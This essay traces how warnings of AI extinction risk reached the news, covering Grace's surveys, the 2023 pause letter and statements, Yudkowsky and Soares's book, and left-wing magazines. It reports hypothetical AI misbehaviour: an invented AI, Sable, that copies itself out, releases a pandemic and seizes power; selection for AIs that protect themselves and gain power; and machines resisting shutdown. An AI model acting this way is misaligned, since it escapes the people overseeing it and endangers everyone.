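Most of Grace's TIME article was about whether a company or country that fears AI should hurry to build it first. In a classic arms race, two rivals keep buying weapons because either would lose by stopping alone. Neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. Grace objects to the comparison with AI because one side can at least win an arms race. If advanced AI escapes control, the AI wins, and the people who built it first lose along with everyone else.

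Whether hurrying makes sense depends on factors that the arms race comparison leaves out, including how much safer a slower pace would be and whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster. It also depends on whose interests are at stake, because an investor may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft while most people have little reason to.

Grace also compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob, so he should go first. Grace thinks people in this position should talk to each other, make agreements they can check and press governments to regulate.

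In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that AI companies are racing but denies that speed is in their interest. She compares them to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another city will get its horse in first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

How persuasive this argument is depends on how likely the soldiers are. A government that accepted the survey's median of 5%, and expected a hostile rival to use the treasure against it, might still decide to pull. The argument is much stronger for someone who puts the danger closer to 50%, or who believes the rival would agree to stop.

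### Grace becomes a subject herself

Vox put Grace on its Future Perfect 50 list in 2023. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, Andrew Marantz's March 2024 article in the New Yorker, opens in her apartment in a converted factory in West Berkeley. Marantz noticed the air purifiers, the stacked food and a machine for laboratory-quality RNA tests, and thought they could belong to a future of ease or to one of "constant vigilance". The survey had presented her as someone who collects other people's opinions, but the article also described how she lived.

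In September 2024, TIME included Grace in its list of the most influential people in AI. Pillay (2024), who wrote the entry, credited her with giving the public some sense of what researchers think, and added that they "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% of respondents, not all of them, wanted such research to be prioritized more than it was. Grace's website says that she or her work has appeared in the media more than a hundred times.

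### The critics and Grace's replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main complaints soon after the 2023 results came out. Grace's FAQ answers most of them.

Grace can most easily rebut the criticism that hardly anyone answered the extinction questions. Few people answered each version because the software showed it to only a random fraction of respondents, not because people skipped it. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page.

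The survey's 15% response rate is harder to defend. Grace points out that this is normal for a mailing of its size, and that a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She suspects that those who answer are more junior, or keener to have their voices heard. An independent survey partly supports her. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and they reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that those who replied were less cited than those who did not. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2%, though the question was worded differently.

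People who worry about AI might also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far a self-selected audience can differ from researchers. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees answered a slightly altered version of Grace's question, and their median answer was around 50%.

Grace took precautions against attracting mainly researchers who were already worried about AI. Her 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the opening page of the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire does not mention extinction either. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so worried enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of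 AI*, the journal version of the study by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women replied less often and gave less extreme answers, while people who had studied in Asia replied less often and gave higher estimates of the risk, so these two biases partly cancel out.

This does not deal with researchers who skip the survey because they find the subject silly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Grace thinks there are few such people, partly because extinction does not come up until the third page, but her evidence is an informal poll with 12 replies.

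The researchers who did not reply would not have to differ much from those who did to change the result. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of those who did not reply would have said the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%. It might still be 2% or 3%, so a bias of this size would make the headline wrong without showing that researchers are unconcerned.

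Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace can point out that answers barely changed when she expanded the survey from two venues to six, but none of the six specialises in ethics.

Dietterich complained that many questions were framed from an "AI-doomer" perspective and required people to assume the arrival of machines that some researchers do not expect. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would kill anyone. Grace replied that half of respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

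Wording affects the answers. In 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every job until 2116, although the two events are almost the same. The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports that people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the institute instead asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

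Grace answers that this has happened only once, to her knowledge, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, which would be odd if a little reflection led people to dismiss the risk. These are good reasons to doubt that people who answered 5% meant almost zero, but weaker reasons to think they meant 5% rather than, say, 1%.

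Dietterich doubts that most respondents do any careful risk analysis, and Grace largely agrees. In the paper, she and her colleagues say that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Their record of predicting technical progress is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 predictions from the 2016 survey against events and judged them, overall, "just right". But in 2023 respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and by September 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that AI had begun to solve problems that had been open for decades. Underestimating progress in mathematics does not show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

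Grace defends the survey on more modest grounds. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false, even if every individual number in it is wrong.

The last complaint is about funding. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, two of the movement's grantmakers, have supported AI Impacts, and the FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey and expected to pay for it before FTX went bankrupt. Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something" and that she had written one of the best pieces against the extinction argument. In the FAQ she says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that paying them reduces bias.

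Nobody has produced evidence that a funder altered a question or a result. But the funding may have been easy to get because the funders already thought the subject important, so its ease is less reassuring than Grace thinks. Funders could influence the news without changing any answers, by paying someone to keep asking researchers about extinction.

### What newer surveys found

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg reported the results in September, and insider.gr published the article in Greek. The median AI expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, the figures were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute told both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their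 estimates roughly doubled.

The experts' 5% and Grace's 5% are for different outcomes. The experts' figure is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely to leave survivors than the outcomes in Grace's survey, so their figure for literal extinction would have to be lower. But Grace's questions also count a future in which AI takes power from people without killing them, and the institute's question does not.

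The MIT AI Risk Initiative produced another 10% estimate that year. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless safeguards improve. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without killing anyone, so the estimate is not the chance that AI will end humanity, which is the subject of NDTV's headline.

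*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey released in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace asked researchers in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. The difference is only a rough sign that opinion in the field has moved, because the two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researcher.

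## How did Yudkowsky and Hendrycks become names in the national press?

Reporters had a number from Grace's survey, and four events in the spring of 2023 gave them people to quote with it. Within about nine weeks, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others asked for a pause in AI development, Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite halt, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed.

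### A pause letter with Musk's name on it

At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on existential risks, particularly those from AI. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter's signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

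A reporter could write about the letter without mentioning the end of humanity. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". One of its notes cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote.

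Musk's signature was the easiest part of the letter to report. The South African newspaper Daily Maverick ran the full text under the headline *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). Two months later, Meyer's Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) still identified it as the letter from Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider covered it and eventually more than 31,000.

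Musk was also a weakness for the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted reports that after the letter came out he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. It also said that executives from the major AI companies had not supported the letter. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, did sign, and his institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

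### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained why in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

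Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training. Governments would lower the cap over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They would also track every GPU sold and make no exceptions for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

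The threat of force follows from Yudkowsky's premise. If one superhuman machine anywhere would kill everyone, a ban protects nobody unless it also binds the countries that refuse to sign it. To someone who thinks the danger is small or distant, the same plan is a reason to start a war over nothing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took roughly that view, objecting that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his plan might cause.

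Vice's headline went further than Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. On Twitter he protested that he meant conventional strikes, and that he would have made it very clear if he had meant a nuclear first strike. But bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war whichever side used them first, so Vice had identified a real danger in the plan.

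The article came up at the White House almost immediately. At the 30 March briefing, transcribed in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the line about everyone on Earth and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". She and several others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October.

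Doocy attributed the line only to "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but his employer, Fox News, named Yudkowsky in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, which also quoted the TIME article at length. By asking an official to respond, Doocy had turned Yudkowsky's forecast into political news, and the laughter gave other writers a scene to open with. Krueger (2023) began *Facing AI extinction*, a comment article for New Scientist, with that scene and told readers that the worry was not crazy.

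Yudkowsky's argument also reached the business pages. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a column in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, explained on 9 April that he feared an AI might escape from the internet and build artificial life forms. The columnist observed that Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium went much further than the pause letter, which by then had more than 15,000 signatures. The letter raised open questions about losing control, while Yudkowsky made a flat prediction that reporters could quote in one line and readers could remember.

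### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss than the unnamed expert from a little-known institute whom Jean-Pierre had laughed at. He had done pioneering work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the harm such systems might do.

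He feared that people would misuse AI, and the Los Angeles Times quoted his remark that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". He also feared that machines might become smarter than people sooner than he had expected. He said he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and "Obviously, I no longer think that." The Center for AI Safety repeated this remark in its newsletter.

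Hinton's resignation was newsworthy, even without new evidence about the risk, because a distinguished scientist was criticising his own life's work and no longer had an employer to promote. It also weakened the impression, common when Khatchadourian profiled Bostrom in 2015, that people who knew the technology were relaxed about it. But Hinton's expertise was in building neural networks, not in forecasting their effects.

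Company heads were also warning publicly about AI. On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation and told it that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

### Twenty-two words

Hendrycks's centre published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. The signatories said that lowering the chance of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no details, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that it left open who should address the problem.

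The statement's vagueness helped Hendrycks collect signatures, since each extra clause would have lost some of them. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that Hendrycks began with a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that the statement then went to the major AI labs, where employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by publication. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

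The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two academics, Hinton and then Bengio, before the heads of AI companies, who are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It labels Hassabis and Amodei "AI Scientists" and Altman an "Other Notable Figure".

According to its introduction, the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it. A researcher might have kept her worries private for fear of looking foolish, and a public list would show her that Hinton and Bengio worried too. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed concern only in private.

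A commenter on LessWrong, replying to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, suggested that anyone arguing that AI was dangerous could now cite its list of signatories instead of repeating that Bill Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking agreed.

### Why pandemics and nuclear war?

Hendrycks compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before Covid-19, so a threat that seems remote may still deserve preparation. Countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so they might cooperate on AI as well. He also invoked J. Robert Oppenheimer and said people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb.

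The comparisons also let the centre suggest how large the danger was without giving a probability. The signatories said only that AI belonged on the same list of priorities as pandemics and nuclear war. But the headline on the centre's press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote that AI should be considered a risk "on a par with" the other two. Some signatories may not have meant to make these claims about the size of the risk.

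At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, apparently did not mean to endorse the extinction claim. According to a LessWrong commenter, he later wrote something like a retraction on his blog, saying that he had focused on the comparisons and not on the word "extinction".

The sentence does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. Readers of the same announcement on the EA Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, guessed at the reasons. One thought a comparison with climate change would provoke both sides of American politics, with the left complaining that the signatories took climate change too lightly and the right concluding that AI risk was just as political. Another thought many people would refuse to rank AI beside climate change.

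### Who was warning whom?

Reporters changed the order of the names. Roose listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before Hinton and Bengio, and his headline credited the warning to "industry leaders". The Los Angeles Times used "AI leaders" in its headline, and DW used "top AI executives". Reporters had good journalistic reasons for this, because a company head who says that his own product might end humanity is unusual, and they can quote him accurately without having to judge whether he is right.

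None of those headlines mentioned Hendrycks, his centre or effective altruism. Several people from or close to the movement had signed, including Peter Singer and Holden Karnofsky. Dustin Moskovitz appears on the list as chief executive of Asana, a software company, but not as the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the centre. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained on Twitter that the centre's funding was opaque, and the Los Angeles Times asked about the funding but got no immediate reply.

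Reporters also made a cynical reading more natural by putting executives first. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. Kantrowitz suspected a bid for influence over regulation, which social media companies had gained after asking for rules. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* complained that the people issuing the warning were profiting from the technology. It quoted Deborah Raji, who asked whether a problem had to threaten extinction to matter.

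The suspicion is reasonable for Altman, whose company stood to gain from investors who believed its product was immensely powerful, and from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It does not explain Hinton, who had given up his job, or the many professors who signed. One EA Forum reader pointed out that professors could also benefit, because signing a statement about extinction is easier than doing anything about the harms their own work contributes to. News organisations had an interest too. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* notes that talk of existential risk sounds dramatic and brings in readers.

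Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the statement "yet another warning". The Bulletin's founders had worked on the atomic bomb, and its editor, John Mecklin, told the Columbia Journalism Review that experts differed significantly over whether machine superintelligence would ever exist. The Review nonetheless suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, because experts were now debating whether it was one. On that reasoning, Hendrycks only had to show that eminent people disagreed about the risk of extinction to get it into the news.

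### What Hendrycks did with the attention

Hendrycks spoke to local and national media. He told ABC7 News, a San Francisco television station, that AI could cause human extinction. In an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC for *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he wrote that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, counted more than 50 major media engagements in its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), besides those about the statement, which had made the front page of the New York Times.

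Hendrycks also wrote for TIME, as Grace did that spring. He argued that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates depending on those traits, and that AI systems fit this description. The centre's newsletter gave the example of social media algorithms, which became more addictive as companies kept the versions that held users' attention. Hendrycks argued that competition would likewise favour AI systems that replace human workers, protect themselves and gain power, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

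The argument does not depend on a brilliant machine with a secret plan, so it may persuade readers who find Yudkowsky's story far-fetched. Its weak point is that people decide which systems to copy. Customers and regulators could reward obedience, as dog breeders did, though the outcome depends on whether competition leaves them time to choose carefully.

On 7 September, TIME (2023) included Hendrycks in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. By December, his centre was saying that the statement had put extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.

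Some of the evidence for that is good. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address. When asked about it at the White House, Jean-Pierre did not treat it as a joke this time, and said the country must first reduce AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

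Other evidence is weaker. The centre's newsletter contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter in March with a new federal research plan that mentioned existential risk from AI, and concluded that the White House had quickly changed its attitude. But the statement cannot have caused the plan, which the administration released a week earlier and officials had probably been drafting for months. The laughter also may not have reflected the views of the government's own specialists.

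### A regulator gives her p(doom)

In November 2023 the hosts of *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, asked Lina Khan for her p(doom). Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. She said she was an optimist and put her p(doom) at about 15%.

A senior official had been asked for a p(doom), a term from the rationalists' forums, and had answered with a number. The number is hard to interpret because p(doom) has no agreed definition. It may mean the probability of extinction alone or of any permanent loss of human control, with or without a deadline. Grace's respondents all read the same sentence before answering, which makes their answers easier to compare. The p(doom) figures people give in interviews fit easily into headlines, but they can't safely be compared with one another.

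Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, had reported on the statement in May. Yudkowsky had given his own figure of 99.5% to Roose.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which became a New York Times best-seller. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, Soares did about half the work of making Yudkowsky's argument readable for a general audience.

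The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis, so every mention of the book repeated the claim. The Times profiled Yudkowsky and called him "A.I.'s prophet of doom". Soares gave interviews, including one for The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode billed as "the best case for the worst case scenario".

The podcast presented Yudkowsky's turn against AI as a conversion. As a teenager he stayed up late, without his parents' knowledge, to post on the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists. He once told an audience at Google that in 100 million years nobody would care who won the World Series, but they would remember the first AI. Soares presented himself as a technological optimist who favours nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets, with superintelligence as his only exception. This makes both men harder to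 dismiss as people who simply dislike technology.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what goals it has. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, yet they crave ice cream and Doritos. In the same way, a machine trained to be helpful could end up with goals its makers never intended. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an invented AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and end any research that could lead to superintelligence.

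### What the reviewers disputed

Even the most sympathetic reviewers had large reservations. The Argument's reviewer agreed that a superintelligence with its own goals could destroy humanity, and compared people trying to outwit one to a five-year-old who plans to trap her parents and eat ice cream. The child does not know which details will give her away, and people facing a far more intelligent machine would not know either.

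The reviewer was less convinced that such a machine would almost certainly have goals fatal to humans, and was as uncertain after reading the book as before. The reviewer also identified two assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The review called the book "very important" and the most frustrating one in years, but still concluded that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

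Kraus (2025) was more sceptical in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He reviewed the book for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, while on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. He doubted that evolution was a good guide, because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. He also argued that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable succeeds partly because its makers barely test it and laboratories are careless, and people could fix both failures.

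Kraus also thought the story was unrealistic about how everyone else would behave. In it, companies adopt Sable uncritically, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and spies who notice its cyberattacks blame human hackers. He expected job losses, scams and other visible disruption to alarm the public long before a superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus said would take a book of its own to assess.

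Lee Konstantinou's hostile review focuses on a different step in the argument, from a machine that wants some power to one that must have all of it. Kraus and The Argument's reviewer instead singled out the idea that AI might become unstoppable very suddenly. If progress is gradual, engineers can find dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and apply their solutions to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first AI able to kill everyone will be unlike anything its makers could safely test, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus replied that they never make clear why the difference should be so sharp. The case for banning research now, instead of watching closely and stopping later, depends heavily on that point.

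### Two ways of asking

Yudkowsky's approach to publicity is almost the opposite of Hendrycks's. Hendrycks left policy out of his statement so that more people would sign it. Yudkowsky thinks, as The Argument's reviewer explains, that people who warn that AI may end life on Earth sound insincere if they then ask only for something modest, such as voluntary audits of companies. He would rather say that AI will kill everyone and ask for a ban.

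The Future of Life Institute has moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's position. Its new statement, dated the month the book was published, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. By August 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. Anyone could sign, so the total reflects the campaign's reach more than public opinion, but the stronger demand had not driven supporters away.

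### The two men in 2026

Yudkowsky and Hendrycks now have different public roles. The Times called Yudkowsky a prophet, and Kraus repeated the label in his review. Hendrycks still warns about extinction, but in his 2026 essay for AI Frontiers he directed the warning at utilitarians inside AI companies.

Newspapers can also cover the risk of extinction from AI without starting from Yudkowsky or Hendrycks. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times and Axios wrote about it because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate. In March 2023, by contrast, Doocy had to quote a man outside the industry, whom he did not name.

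## How did the argument enter left-wing magazines?

In January 2024, eight months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the American socialist magazine Jacobin ran a cover story on human extinction in its winter issue, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, by the freelance writer Garrison Lovely. Lovely (2024) complained that socialists usually wrote about AI to point out discrimination or lost jobs, and had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that it could kill everyone. He argued that politicians were already alarmed and would listen to whoever took the technology seriously, so socialists were "ceding their seat at the table" if they left that to technologists.

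Lovely says in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the story took five months and drew on interviews or written exchanges with three dozen people. They included Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher David Chalmers, employees of AI companies, and researchers known for exposing harm AI already does, such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji.

Lovely interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared AI to a machine that "prints gold" until it ignites the atmosphere. He also drew on a Future of Life Institute podcast in which Dan Hendrycks said that competition makes companies cut corners on safety whatever their intentions. He mentioned Katja Grace once, for an essay arguing that people need not build every technology they can.

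Lovely also cited Grace's survey in the story, without naming her. He wrote that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. He seems to have taken the share from a question about an "extremely bad" outcome and the words about disempowerment from another question.

### A socialist from inside the movement

About halfway through the story, Lovely disclosed his own ties to effective altruism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was the leading funder of AI safety organisations, including many in the article. He had once received a grant from Effective Altruism Funds, which gets money from Open Philanthropy, for work at New York Focus, a nonprofit that covers New York politics. After discovering the movement in 2017, he began giving 10% to 20% of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming. He also helped organise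 a local group and worked for a charity close to the movement. He had viewed its AI wing "with some wariness".

The grant paid for coverage of New York, so it is weak evidence that anyone paid for the magazine's cover story. Lovely's years in the effective altruism movement probably mattered more than the grant. Like Kelsey Piper at Vox, he knew the argument before he reported on it.

Lovely explained how he combined the two loyalties in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast (2024). Both had attracted him at about the same time, after Donald Trump's election and a job at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he worked on a project for the American immigration enforcement agency. He thinks they are "radically egalitarian", because both value a stranger abroad as much as a neighbour. But effective altruists ask billionaires to donate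 more, while socialists ask why anyone has so much money. Socialists also tend to dislike effective altruism's dependence on rich donors and its preference for quiet influence over mass protest.

He gave Greenberg two reasons the left had ignored AI. Many leftists doubted that the technology would ever work as promised. Others associated it with Silicon Valley and assumed that anyone who worried about it was a political enemy.

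### The company replaces the machine

Lovely begins the argument that AI could end humanity with companies competing for customers, whereas the mathematician Olle Häggström begins with a machine and its goals. Safety work costs money and delays products, so a company that does it thoroughly may lose to one that does not. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard over the objections of employees, who called it "a pathological liar".

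Lovely argues that good intentions offer little protection. The three leading AI companies all began as independent organisations with a mission, and by 2024 each either belonged to a technology giant or had taken billions of dollars from one. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within a week Altman, his executives and Microsoft had arranged his return and the removal of most of the directors who had voted against him.

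The episode is good evidence that such a board has little power against investors and staff. But later reporting, which Lovely cites, found that the directors had acted mainly because they mistrusted Altman, so it is not a clear case of profit overriding safety.

Lovely then writes that the companies hope artificial general intelligence will give them the perfect employee, one that needs no rest. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told him that a perfectly efficient market economy would have no people in it, because humans "are just very inefficient creatures for making money".

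Lovely also changes the argument about the off switch. In Häggström's account, a machine would try to stay switched on because it could not otherwise reach its goal. He points out that the machine's owners would want it on too. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

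The story ends with the line "it's capitalism versus humanity", which goes further than the argument does. A government laboratory with no shareholders would still not know how to make a very capable machine share human goals, which is the problem Piper feared readers would miss. It might also hurry to beat a rival country. Lovely later granted this second point in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with Nathan J. Robinson of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. Lovely said that capitalism had driven the recent recklessness but that the underlying cause was "competition in general", between countries as well as companies.

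Many leftists thought the warnings were a way for AI companies to exaggerate the power of their products. Lovely asked why, if the technology giants wanted to spread the idea, their leaders had not signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Most of its nearly 700 signatories were academics. None worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM, none was a Meta executive, and only one, Dustin Moskovitz, ran a publicly traded company.

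Lovely's own reporting weakens this reply. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, and he had just described how heavily all three depended on the giants. Cotra made a better argument. If companies are building something that will kill everyone, she told him, the law should restrict them very strictly, so fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have".

### What the left holds against effective altruists

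Jacobin had attacked the movement eight months before it published Lovely's story. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) named longtermists as key players in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict semiconductor exports. According to the article, they feared what an authoritarian government might do with advanced AI.

A month after the cover story, the same writer criticized the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024). The center is a think tank at Georgetown University with funding from Open Philanthropy. Some of its members and alumni held senior White House posts and had argued publicly for using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

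Their jobs and published views make it plausible that people with ties to the movement's money helped shape the controls, but don't show that fear of extinction was the reason. Many American officials who had never heard of longtermism wanted to hold China back, and Jacobin acknowledged that many commentators attributed the controls to that aim.

Lovely accepted part of the criticism. His position showed that a socialist could believe AI might end humanity and still oppose what some of the people warning about it had done in Washington. In the cover story he wrote that some policy researchers worried about existential risk had "likely played a role" in the controls. He wanted the United States and China to cooperate, and he told Robinson that the idea of a clash of civilisations over AI was "potentially the most dangerous idea of the 21st century".

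By August 2026 Jacobin was blaming the technology industry for the rivalry with China. Its article *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the race a convenient shield against attempts to limit the industry's power. People who want to slow AI down make a similar complaint, since competition with China is the objection they hear most often.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to these ideologies and, further back, to eugenics. In their view, people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it have related beliefs, and both want a future dominated by improved or artificial beings. Truthdig's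 *Machine Learning MAGA* makes a similar criticism of Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel, who in its account want to fill the cosmos with trillions of "digital people".

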